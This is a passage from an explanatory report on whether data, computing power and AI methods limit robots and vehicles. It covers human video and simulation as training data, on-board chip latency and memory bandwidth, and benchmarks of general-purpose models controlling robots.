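The main weakness of these centres is their limited variety. Liu Lige, who runs the warehouse robot work at JD Logistics, told Gasgoo that laboratory parcels have standard shapes, while real warehouses contain reflective packaging, floppy bags and tangled tape.

*HumanScale* pretrained copies of one model on 100 to 5,000 hours of teleoperated data from various robots, trained each copy further on 15 tasks, and measured how well it predicted a robot's movements. More pretraining data steadily reduced the error on those 15 tasks, but on 25 new tasks the error stayed near 0.025 regardless of the amount of data.

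Pooling data from different robots is another way to add variety, but their recordings are often incompatible. The Chinese company XYZ Embodied AI tried to train on more than 200,000 recordings from over 20 brands of robot. Its chief executive told Gasgoo that the result was unusable until the company converted all the camera angles and joint readings to a single format.

### Handheld and worn devices

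A person can also record a demonstration using a handheld gripper that resembles the robot's and has a camera attached. The gripper's path and how far it is open serve as the action data. People can therefore record where they live or work, without buying a robot. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of data come from more than 1,700 settings, including homes, shops, industrial sites and outdoor spaces.

In the scaling tests described earlier, more handheld recordings in the first stage of training led to more completed tasks on real robots. But the recordings don't show what a particular robot arm can reach or how quickly its motors respond. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* therefore went through a second stage, which included more than 7,200 hours of robot data the company had collected in real homes. Handheld grippers also have only two fingers, so the recordings can't teach a robot to use a five-fingered hand.

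### First-person human video

Video from a head-mounted camera is cheaper still, and the wearer can record it while doing an ordinary job. For *Egocentric-100K*, 14,228 factory workers recorded 100,405 hours, an average of seven hours each.

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) showed how such video can train a robot hand. Software tracks the camera and 21 points on each of the wearer's hands, then converts the finger positions into joint angles for a 22-joint robot hand. A model learns to predict these movements. The Nvidia-led team pretrained versions of the model on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video, then trained each on 20 to 100 robot demonstrations of every test task. The five tasks included unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe. The average completion score, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours.

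The error in predicting human movements followed this line almost exactly:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper defines D as hours of video, but by that definition the error would turn negative at about 3,000 hours. D is probably in thousands of hours, which gives an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours, 0.015 at 20,000 and zero at about 3 million. Nvidia already has a million hours, and the gains must slow down before 3 million because nobody can predict another person's movements perfectly.

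In *HumanScale*, 5,000 hours of pretraining on human video also led to a lower error on new tasks than 5,000 hours on robot data (0.0204 versus 0.0254). Part of the reason is that people work faster than teleoperated robots. 100 hours of video contained about 45,000 demonstrations, compared with 8,000 in 100 hours of robot data. On real robots, the model pretrained on video succeeded 90% of the time with unfamiliar objects, while a model with no such pretraining scored zero. That test included no model pretrained on robot data, so it doesn't show that video works better than robot data on real robots, although the paper's summary suggests it does.

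*Open-HumanWAM* extended the range to 50,000 hours of human video and measured how often the robot completed tasks in simulation. In familiar scenes, success stayed between 87% and 89% regardless of the amount of video. With random clutter, lighting and backgrounds, it rose from 8% without human video to 43% with all of it. In another test, the model trained on 1,000 hours of video and had to predict the hands' movements as well as the future images. Video was much less useful without hand tracking. Success with unfamiliar backgrounds was 13% when the hand movements were left out, compared with 35% when they were supplied for only half the video.

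Ordinary video now looks useful for pretraining robots, although Goldberg had argued that software couldn't extract finger movements from it accurately enough for robot learning. About four-fifths of the *Open-HumanWAM* data came from internet video with estimated wrist positions, and the model still improved as the dataset grew.

### How much human video equals one robot demonstration?

Several studies have tried to estimate how much human data it takes to replace a given amount of robot data. *HumanEgo* (2026) fixed a policy's total training data at 30 minutes and varied the mix of human and robot data. *WAM-TTT* (2026) replaced half of the robot demonstrations of each task with human ones. *EgoHumanoid-V2* (2026) trained separate policies for a humanoid robot on human demonstrations and on robot demonstrations.

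| Study | Robot data | Alternative | Score with robot data | Score with alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *HumanEgo* | 30 minutes | 30 minutes of human video | 65% | 95% |
| *WAM-TTT* | 200 demonstrations | 100 robot and 100 human | 74% | 74% |
| *EgoHumanoid-V2*, closing a laptop | 50 demonstrations | 200 human | 63% | 53% |
| *EgoHumanoid-V2*, pulling a curtain | 50 demonstrations | 200 human | 57% | 53% |

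One human demonstration was therefore worth from less than a quarter of a robot demonstration to more than a whole one. The result depends on how closely the human recordings match the robot's task, how well the method hides the difference between a hand and a gripper, and whether researchers count demonstrations, minutes or wages. In the curtain task, 200 human demonstrations took 27% less labour than 50 robot ones, because human demonstrations don't require a second worker to reset the robot.

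Small amounts of human data may help little, and can even make a robot perform worse. In *UniWAM* (2026), adding human video to an equal amount of robot data hurt performance when the datasets were small, and began to help at about 1,000 hours. *EgoVerse* (2026) found that eight hours of varied human recordings helped little unless the training data also included people doing the robot's own tasks in matching conditions.

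This matching data can be small. Zheng and colleagues added a stage between pretraining and the final tasks, using about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings of the same tabletop tasks. The robot could then learn a new task from 100 human demonstrations and one robot demonstration, scoring 0.88 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing bottles. Without either the large video dataset or the matching stage, it failed. Large human datasets seem to remove most, but not all, of the need for robot data.

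### Simulation and generated video

Simulation can produce training data with almost no human time. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) starts from one short video of a person doing a task. Software reconstructs the objects in 3D, creates similar objects to replace them, and plans how a robot would do the same task. One minute of human work and about two and a half hours on a single chip produced 2,000 demonstrations. Teleoperators would need about 27 hours to record that many, at 48 seconds per demonstration.

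Simulation has worked best for teaching robots to move their whole bodies. Skild AI's robots learned soccer from more than 140 years of simulated play and then played on a real pitch, according to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026). That is about 1.2 million hours of data that nobody had to record, more than the largest human datasets contain.

The sim-to-real gap is wider for manipulation than for walking. Goldberg explains that grasping depends on tiny deformations and on friction from microscopic bumps, which engineers can hardly measure, let alone simulate. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass or drops it. A walking robot's foot also slips and bends, but the robot can usually correct its balance with the next step.

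Simulated hours are therefore not worth the same as real ones. *Zetta-RSR* (2026), which combines human, simulated and real-robot data, reports 60 "demo-equivalent hours" for 1,500 recordings as a measure of volume, not training value. The panel covered by 虎嗅网 saw simulation mainly as a source of data on failures and dangerous situations, such as work in a nuclear plant, that nobody could record safely.

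World models can also make artificial data by generating video of the effects a robot's movements would have. *DreamDojo* was trained to do this on 44,000 hours of first-person video. The video lacks action data, so the system first infers a numerical code for whatever changed between frames and uses that instead.

A world model could produce many versions of a scene cheaply, but it can also show a cup sticking to a gripper that never closed, and a policy trained on that video would learn the mistake. World models also need physical data of their own, and Yao says in *China's robot firms' lament* (Chen, 2026) that there is too little of it. The evidence for generated video is much weaker than for human video, because the studies above measured the benefit of real recordings.

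### Can video teach dexterity without touch?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks developers are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, he says that speech recognition, image labelling and language models learned from huge datasets, but only after engineers had put the data into a form that kept what mattered. For speech, they could build on decades of telephone research into which parts of a sound a listener needs. No such tradition exists for touch, which people have never learned to record, store and replay.

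Brooks then argues that human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a laboratory video he describes, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. A camera would record her movements but not the sensations that guided them. Brooks concludes that profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

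*EgoScale* provides evidence against the strong version of this argument. Its robot separated single cards from a deck and used a syringe, guided by cameras and the positions of its own joints. When the researchers removed finger movements from the pretraining data, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Restoring them helped considerably, so some of the trouble that seemed to come from a lack of touch came from missing information about motion. Dyna's robot learned to turn keys with a million hours of video, which supports the same conclusion.

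But none of these robots came close to human reliability on such tasks, and some of their failures are the kind Brooks would expect. In the one-shot bottle test, the robot tended to lose its grip once the cap came off. The woman with numb fingertips eventually lit her match, which suggests that vision can replace some touch, though the work is slower and involves more mistakes. Brooks is probably right that tasks with hidden contacts or delicate forces will need touch data. Very little of it exists. 虎嗅网's panel mentioned a dataset of 3,000 hours and blamed the shortage on sensors.

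Others expect much faster progress. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called useful humanoids "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025, according to Scientific American. Dyna Robotics sees a clear path to 10 million hours of human video. Generalist AI declared in November 2025 that robotics was "no longer limited by data", but it nearly doubled its own dataset within the next five months, which suggests that it still found more data useful. All of these people and companies have a commercial interest in their forecasts, including Brooks, whose current company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

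### Data from robots already at work

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he doubts that investors will wait. He proposes deploying useful robots sooner by combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as geometric calculations of how an arm should move. Engineers can test and repair each part separately, which makes the robot more reliable. Once deployed, the robots record data that improves them and prepares them for related jobs.

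Ambi Robotics is his main example. Over four years, its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded about 193,000 hours (22 years) of data. Paying customers bore much of the cost, and the data helped the company move from sorting parcels to stacking them. Robotera, a Chinese company, used the same approach with robots in parcel depots. Its co-founder Xi Yue told Yicai Global that the robots' accuracy was low on the first day and improved significantly with data from the job. He expects later robots to need weeks for an improvement that at first took months.

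The objection is that data from an easy, repetitive job is also easy and repetitive. Ambi's figures imply about 520 parcels an hour, and Goldberg says the machines drop one a few times an hour, so more than 99% of the recordings show a routine success. Factory robots that weld the same joint all day produce even more repetitive data, and Goldberg notes that their owners save little of it.

*Open-HumanWAM* compared two sets of 100 hours of human video, one covering 62 tasks and the other 2,288. Its fitted curves imply that training on the broader, less repetitive set led to a success rate about 8 percentage points higher with unfamiliar backgrounds. A parcel-sorting robot spends all its hours on one task, so its data would presumably be even less useful for learning to fold shirts.

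A large fleet still collects many failures. At three dropped parcels an hour, 193,000 hours would contain nearly 600,000 drops, each with a record of what went wrong. The parcels also vary, even if the task doesn't. This data is excellent for improving parcel sorting, provided the company has a system for finding the failures and training on them. Wu Wei, chief executive of Manifold AI, told Gasgoo that robot companies concentrate on collecting data and neglect the cleaning, labelling and quality checks that self-driving companies rely on.

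A robot produces fewer new failures as it improves. If a company halves the drop rate, it needs twice as many working hours to collect the same number of failures, so the fleet has to keep growing or take on harder jobs. The company also has to get its first robots accepted. Xi says a robot should score about 70 out of 100 before it starts work, and a robot that can't reach that level in any paid job collects no working data.

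## Is computing power a limit for robots and vehicles?

Computing power can limit robots and vehicles because developers need it in data centres to train a policy, and each machine needs enough of it, on board or over a network, to run that policy in time. Training compute constrains large robot developers less than data does. The chips inside robots are a tighter limit than training compute, because they restrict how large a policy can be and how quickly it responds.

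### The 1% estimate

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest manipulation models used about 1% of the training compute of frontier models. It estimated the compute of 26 models that had been tested on a real manipulation task, then fitted a trend line to the 14 that were among the five largest when released. The 1% figure compares this line with the trend line for frontier models on August 6, 2025. Training compute for the largest manipulation models had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2018, nearly as fast as for frontier models, so the gap was not closing.

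Epoch AI's compute estimates for robot models count all the training behind any parameter that affects what the robot does, including earlier training on text and images. Most of the compute counted this way was for training unrelated to robots. In a subset of ten models, the largest amount of robot-specific training was about 10^23 FLOP, for Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, which is roughly a sixth of that model's total.

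The 1% figure compares two trend lines. Among individual models, the largest robot model from 2025 in the data used 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 0.3% of the compute of xAI's Grok 4. But Epoch AI left out models whose compute it could not estimate, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics. Under Epoch AI's rule, all of Gemini's training compute would count toward a robot model built on it, so the true gap may have been smaller.

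For newer models, the chips and hours that developers report allow rough estimates of training compute. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026) reports about 525 A100 chip-hours for each of its main training runs. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, so if the chips averaged 30% of that speed, each run took about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP. The same method gives about 6 × 10^19 FLOP for the 14.7 hours on four H200 chips in *Adapting Video Models for Robot Control via Motion-guided Asymmetric Prediction* (2026), and 1.7 × 10^20 for the 20 hours on eight H100s in *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026). These are research runs that adapt existing models, and the estimates exclude the compute used to train those existing models.

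Nvidia's GR00T 2, from November 2026, is a much larger effort. According to 虎嗅网, Nvidia pretrained it on about 403,000 hours of human video, 10,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. At 30 frames a second and 256 tokens a frame, this data would come to about 12 trillion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters would need 6 × 7 billion × 12 trillion, or about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, to train on every frame once. Skipping frames would lower this figure, while a larger model or repeated passes would raise it.

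| Model or run | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Fraction of Grok 4's compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM-SayCan, including its language model | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1/200 |
| Cosmos-Predict1, adapted to control a robot | 2025 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1/360 |
| GR00T N1.5, all training | 2025 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 1/860 |
| GR00T N1.5, robot-specific training | 2025 | about 10^23 | 1/5,000 |
| GR00T 2, rough estimate for one pass | 2026 | about 5 × 10^23 | 1/1,000 |
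| One run in *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence* | 2026 | about 2 × 10^20 | about 1/3,000,000 |

Epoch AI's totals also leave out the compute used to run simulations and generate training data, as do its totals for frontier models. The omission probably matters more for robots, because developers rely on artificial data to make up for scarce recordings. For example, Nvidia's Cosmos world models generated training data for GR00T N1. Training the largest Cosmos model took an estimated 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 20 times Epoch AI's total for GR00T N1. Adding all of that compute to GR00T N1's total would overstate it, because the Cosmos models have other uses.

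### Is there a compute overhang?

Epoch AI inferred that robotics has a compute overhang, meaning that computing power is available but developers cannot yet use it well because something else is in short supply. Many of the strongest manipulation models came from companies that also train far larger models, so these companies could have used more computing power on robots if they had expected it to help. Epoch AI thinks scarce data and hardware constraints probably stopped them, and that progress could speed up if these constraints eased.

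Chip makers put more weight on computing power. At the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing, Zhang Jianzhong, chief executive of the chip maker Moore Threads, said that many teams train vision-language-action models on a few dozen chips, or even a few. He argued that a breakthrough like GPT's would need clusters of thousands or tens of thousands of chips, according to Yicai's *跑步只是入场券，机器人下一步拼什么？* (2026). Moore Threads would profit from selling those chips, but Zhang still called training data the biggest problem.

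One robot company is now buying compute on that scale. In September 2026, the humanoid maker Figure agreed to buy at least $3.5 billion of computing power from the cloud company Nscale. The Next Web's *Nscale is selling Figure $3.5bn of compute and buying a stake* reports that the deal covers up to 100,000 Nvidia chips, with the first due in the second half of 2027. Even if each chip were no faster than an H100 and ran at 30% of its peak speed, 100,000 of them could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, or 2,600 times the compute used for the robot-specific training of GR00T N1.5.

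The purchase shows that Figure expects to need far more compute, but it is weak evidence that a shortage limits robots today. *Figure AI Commits $3.5B to Nscale Compute for Its Humanoid Robot Push* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the commitment is nearly twice what Figure has raised from investors. Nscale also took a stake in Figure, and Nvidia has invested in both companies, so the deal partly reflects the suppliers' interest in selling chips.

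Epoch AI and Zhang may be describing different developers. A university group with eight chips can't test whether a model ten times larger would work better, whatever data it has. For developers with large clusters, the 2026 experiments with RoboJEPA and at Xiaomi support Epoch AI's view, since both suggested that data was the main limit.

Developers might also use the overhang by letting existing frontier models control robots, rather than by training larger robot models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) points out that small vision-language models already handle the language and object recognition that robots need, so a new frontier model usually brings little improvement. But it suggests that a capable enough frontier model could control robots itself or greatly improve how developers train them, in which case today's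 robot scaling laws would underestimate future progress.

This has begun to happen. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120, a set of robot tasks, according to 虎嗅网. Under Epoch AI's counting rule, a real robot controlled by such a model would be credited with all of the model's training compute, and the hundredfold gap would disappear. However, GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds to process each input and produce an output, and a car on a motorway would travel more than half a kilometre in that time.

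### Time, power, heat and price

A car moving at 30 metres a second (about 67 miles an hour) travels 3 metres during a 100-millisecond delay. It needs roughly 64 metres to stop with firm braking, so an extra 3 metres is usually tolerable. A one-second delay would add 30 metres.

Robots move more slowly than vehicles but may need more frequent corrections. A robot corrected 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each step. In *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026), Physical Intelligence's model π0.5 took 127 milliseconds to run on Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a current robot computer, and 310 milliseconds on the older Jetson Orin. Even on the newer chip, six corrections would be due before the model produced its first output. *LiteVLA-H* (2026), a paper on controlling drones, notes that camera exposure, sensor data transfer and motor response add to the delay.

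A faster chip helps, but it generally needs more electricity. The Jetson Thor draws up to 130 watts, so at full power it would use 13% of a one-kilowatt-hour battery every hour, not counting what the motors use. An RTX 5090, a desktop graphics chip, draws up to 575 watts and would empty the same battery in under two hours. Nearly all this electricity turns into heat, which the robot must remove from a compact body that its motors also warm. The chip has to slow down if it gets too hot.

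Price matters more for on-board chips than for data-centre chips, because every machine needs its own. Yang Yuxin, chief marketing officer of the chip maker Black Sesame, told Yicai that on-board chips might reach acceptable performance and cost in three to five years, and that the software would take longer.

### Why memory slows robot chips

The next table compares two current on-board chips with the RTX 5090. The figures come from *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) and *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026).

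| Chip | Peak speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor | 258 | 273 | 40–130 W |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395 | 59 | 256 | 45–120 W |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (desktop) | 210 | 1,792 | 575 W |

The Thor matches the desktop chip in arithmetic but has less than a sixth of its memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from memory. A chip has to fetch a model's parameters before it can calculate with them, so the shortest possible time for each part of a calculation is

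time = max(operations ÷ arithmetic speed, bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

For the lunar rover's policy, this formula gives at least 108 milliseconds per prediction on the RTX 5090, where arithmetic is the limit, and at least 340 milliseconds on the Thor, where memory is the limit. At full power, the Thor would still use less energy per prediction, about 44 joules compared with 62 joules for the RTX 5090.

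Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0, which has about 2.7 billion parameters, shows how tight the limit is. For each prediction, the chip reads the 2.4 billion parameters for images and language once, and the 0.3 billion for movement ten times, because it refines the movement in steps. At two bytes per parameter, that is about 10.8 gigabytes. Fetching it takes 40 milliseconds on a Thor, already twice the 20 milliseconds available at 50 corrections a second. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed version of this calculation and gets 53 milliseconds. It also estimates the speed of larger models with the same design.

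| Parameters | Predictions per second on a Jetson Thor | Predictions per second on a B100 data-centre chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.7 billion | 19 | 314 |
| 9.1 billion | 3.9 | 74 |
| 16.7 billion | 2.1 | 40 |
| 81.3 billion | does not fit in memory | 9.6 |

These are upper limits that assume perfect software. In Jiang and colleagues' test on a desktop chip, a carefully tuned program reached 73–83% of the speed their method predicted.

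Ordinary software falls much further short. Xu, Tan and colleagues measured 19 set-ups, made up of 18 public models, one of which had two ways of generating actions. On the Thor, a prediction took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds, and only 10 of the 19 set-ups produced actions fast enough for a simulated robot that needed 20 a second. Better software and lower-precision numbers made π0.5 run 7.2 times faster on the same chip, so developers can still gain a lot of speed without new hardware.

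Model size explained at most 15% of the variation in delay between these models. Two models with between 3 and 4 billion parameters differed 53-fold in delay, because the slower one, VLA-0, writes its actions as 208 separate tokens and needs a pass through the whole model for each. Jiang and colleagues found that delay rises almost in proportion to size when models share the same design. A developer with a slow robot should therefore reduce the number of passes before shrinking the model.

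Storing each parameter in fewer bits reduces the data that the chip must fetch. For π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, Xu, Tan and colleagues got their largest gain by combining 4-bit parameters with software written for the chip. Compression may not extend a robot's battery life, though. *LoopQ* (2026) tested compressed models in closed loop on a Thor, and none used less energy than the original. The test ran for only ten episodes, and it measured the energy used by the whole board, which was also running the simulator.

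### Controlling a fast machine with a slow model

The simplest remedy is to predict many actions at once. π0 predicts 50 at a time, enough for one second at 50 actions a second, so the robot no longer has to pause during a delay of 127 milliseconds. Jiang and colleagues estimated that predicting 250 actions instead of 50 would increase the total delay on a B100 by only 11%.

However, the robot is then acting on old information. If a cup slips just after the camera takes an image, the robot may continue for up to a second with movements meant for an upright cup. A developer can shorten this delay by replacing the plan before it runs out. With a new prediction after every ten actions, the robot would respond to new images five times a second, and the model would have 200 milliseconds for each prediction.

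Another remedy is two-speed control, in which a large, slow model plans the task and a small, fast one controls the movements. The slow model can take several seconds to select a step, such as clearing the plates before wiping the table. The fast model then uses recent images to guide the gripper to each plate. GR00T 2 works this way, with a separate reasoning model that plans and checks its work. According to 虎嗅网, robots using this arrangement assembled three kinds of toy, succeeding in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts at each. A faster version of GR00T 2 takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction, so it too has to predict several actions at once to control a robot 50 times a second.

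Running the parts of a single policy at two different speeds helps less. Jiang and colleagues estimated that running π0's language part five times a second on a Thor, and its vision and action parts as fast as possible, would raise the prediction rate only from 19 a second to 28. The gain is small because the action part still has to fetch its parameters ten times for each prediction.

Developers can also train a small model to copy a large one, a method called distillation. The large model runs in a data centre, where it has no time limit, and produces the correct output for millions of recorded scenes. The small model is trained to reproduce those outputs and then runs on the machine. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a small model that runs 32 times a second on a desktop chip and uses less than a gigabyte of memory. But a copy can fail in scenes that the large model never labelled, and small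 models generally do worse than large ones, as they did in Xiaomi's tests.

### Running the policy over a network

A robot can avoid the limits of its own chip by sending camera images to a more powerful computer and receiving actions in return. Jiang and colleagues estimated the total delay for π0 over several kinds of connection.

| Where the policy runs | Connection | Delay per prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
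| On the robot (Jetson Thor) | None | 53 ms |
| Nearby server (B100) | Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms |
| Nearby server (B100) | 5G | 28 ms |
| Nearby server (B100) | 4G | 73 ms |
| Distant data centre (B100) | 4G | 273 ms |

Remote computing is faster than the on-board chip when the connection is good. It could also be cheaper, because robots can share a remote chip. A B100 that makes 314 predictions a second could in theory serve about 300 robots that each need one new sequence of actions a second.

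These estimates assume a steady connection, but networks sometimes drop out. A robot arm can stop safely when its actions run out, so a factory with reliable Wi-Fi may accept the risk. A humanoid can't safely stop mid-step, and a car at 108 km/h would travel 30 metres during a one-second gap. Vehicles therefore need to carry the computers that steer and brake, though they can still receive remote advice once they have stopped.

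Some robot developers have made the same choice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* describes a model that runs on the robot itself because many robots must work without network delays or an internet connection. The model builds on Gemma, Google's family of small models, so it lacks some of the capability of a larger model.

### Which limit binds cars and which binds robots?

Cars have more power to spare for computing. An electric car at motorway speed uses roughly 20 kilowatts, so a 130-watt chip adds less than 1% to its power use and a 575-watt chip about 3%. Waymo and Tesla already carry passengers without a driver, so the limits of on-board computing do not rule out driverless service.

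Computing power limits which models a car can use. To keep the delay short, Cruise drove its test car with a much smaller version of DriveGPT than the one that predicted best. Models that reason in words before acting make this problem worse. In 2026, Nvidia presented LCDrive, which replaces the words with compact numerical codes that a car's computer can process faster. In training, a lack of data on rare events seems to be a more serious problem than a lack of computing power.

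For robots, slow computing matters most when objects move unexpectedly or contact forces change quickly. It matters much less in sorting parcels or tidying a room, where a robot can pause. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot capabilities for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people. A robot that takes three times as long can do nearly seven hours of human work in a 20-hour day. One that takes ten times as long can do only two hours' worth, which few employers would pay much for. Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new objects, places and tasks the main obstacle to deployment, rather than speed.

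On-board chips may nevertheless be holding back transfer indirectly by keeping models small. Zhang put most vision-language-action models at about 7 billion parameters, and the estimates for π0 suggest that a Thor would run a model of that size only about five times a second. For a given dataset, training compute is proportional to the number of parameters, so a limit on model size also limits how much compute developers can usefully spend. More data would therefore let developers use only part of the overhang. To use the rest, they would need faster on-board chips, dependable networks or small models that perform almost as well as the large ones they copy.

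## Do advances in AI methods carry over to physical machines?

Better AI methods help robots, but unevenly. Progress in recognising objects, following instructions and planning carries over well, while progress in force, touch and fine timing has lagged. Robots benefit in three ways: from pretraining on text and images, from learning by trial and error after learning by imitation, and from general-purpose models that control a robot themselves. General-purpose models have advanced fastest, and in autumn 2026 they overtook dedicated robot policies on some tests.

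### Pretraining on text and images

In 2023, Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, one of the first vision-language-action models. The company took a model trained on text and images from the web and trained it further on robot recordings, with each movement written as a short string of numbers so that the model could produce movements the same way it produced sentences. In situations that the recordings did not cover, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. RT-2 was also far larger, so pretraining on web data may not explain the whole gain.

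When told to pick up an extinct animal, RT-2 chose a toy dinosaur, using knowledge from web data rather than from its robot recordings. But its developers found that the web data gave it no new physical skills. It could only apply movements from its robot recordings to new objects and instructions. Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) describe much the same limit in newer models in *Teach and Grow*. They write that web pretraining helps a robot interpret an instruction or recognise an object, but doesn't supply the information about geometry, motion and contact that it needs to act reliably.

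Physical Intelligence's π0.5, from 2025, could put clothes in laundry baskets, tidy objects away and make beds in homes that were not in its training data. Its training data came from about 104 homes, according to Rivière and Denain, and it performed almost as well as a comparison model trained in the test homes, though it often needed more than one try. When Physical Intelligence left web data out of the training mix, performance fell most on unfamiliar kinds of objects, where knowledge from text and pictures should help.

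The Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained policy with single-task policies in 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. After further training on each task, the pretrained policy matched or beat the single-task policies on nearly all tasks. However, Toyota pretrained it mostly on robot recordings, so the result is better evidence for broad pretraining than for the use of web data.

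In the late 2010s, adapting a pretrained language model became better than training a new one for each task. Rivière and Denain think robot manipulation is now reaching the same point, since every leading company working on the hardest tasks starts from a pretrained model.

### Trial and error after imitation

A policy trained only on demonstrations tends to copy the operator's slowness, and its training data contains few examples of recovering from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning can help with both problems by letting the robot practise. But a robot that needs three minutes to fold a shirt can make at most 480 attempts a day, while a language model can make millions of attempts at mathematics problems. Robot developers therefore need methods that learn a lot from each attempt.

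Physical Intelligence developed such a method for π0.6 in November 2025. The robot attempts a task, and a person takes over when it is about to fail. A second network learns from these attempts to estimate how close the robot is to finishing at any moment. The developers use these estimates to label each movement as better or worse than expected. The network that controls the robot then trains on all the labelled recordings, including the failures. When the robot is put to work, the developers instruct this network to produce only the better kind of movement.

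On some of the hardest tasks, this practice more than doubled how many the robot finished per hour and roughly halved its failures. The tasks tested included making espresso and folding varied laundry. Xiaomi's results imply that halving failures through pretraining alone takes about ten times as much data. The two companies used different tasks, but practice looks like a much more efficient way to improve at a job the robot can already partly do. π0.6 also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, according to Rivière and Denain.

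Other developers, including Generalist AI for GEN-1, have used reinforcement learning in similar ways. ByteDance's GR-RL threads shoelaces through eyelets with an 83% success rate but takes about five times as long as a person.

A robot's attempts at a physical task are harder to score than attempts at mathematics or programming problems. If the task is folding a shirt, someone has to judge whether the shirt is well folded or train a model to judge it. Someone also has to crumple the shirt again before the next attempt.

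### General-purpose models at the controls

A general-purpose model can control a robot without further training by the robot's owner. It receives camera images, writes code or calls software tools to move the robot, and uses the result to choose the next action.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then had ten scored attempts at each task, each with a new room, lighting and layout. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

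The results varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed to play a melody on a toy piano, add a number on an abacus or fit a part onto a cart that a conveyor had delivered. All the models walked the robot to its goal every time. These four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes, so it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

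Playground, a company that evaluates robot policies, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that general-purpose models also hold the top two places in an index of many robot benchmarks. The index measures the odds that one policy outscores another on the same benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of outscoring π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024, are about 100 to 1. The leading policy's odds rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, compared with 2.4-fold in the year before.

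Some of this progress seems to come from general ability. Among 21 language models in the index, those that were better at coding were usually better at controlling robots too, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical rankings). But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot-control rating is 382 points above what its coding scores predict, which corresponds to about nine times the odds of winning. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored far better at coding than the earlier Gemini 4 Argon but gained only 70 points at robot control. Playground suspects that some developers now train their general-purpose models specifically for robot use, though its public results can't confirm this. If so, part of the recent jump comes from that training and not from general improvements in chatbots.

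Dedicated policies kept an advantage over general-purpose models in handling objects until at least October. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on a Chinese news site, reports a simulated test of four general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. The models scored far above dedicated policies on following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a dedicated policy, Paimon, on tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. After a hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands.

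There are fewer results from real robots. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, used GPT-6 Astra to control a two-armed robot for Toloka, a company that sells AI training data. The model succeeded 90% of the time on a test of choosing the right object, compared with 30% for conventional control software, and each attempt cost about $5. On the hardest tasks of RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark with real robots, Playground reports that the best general-purpose model completes one in ten, and that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115.

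### Planning is ahead of control

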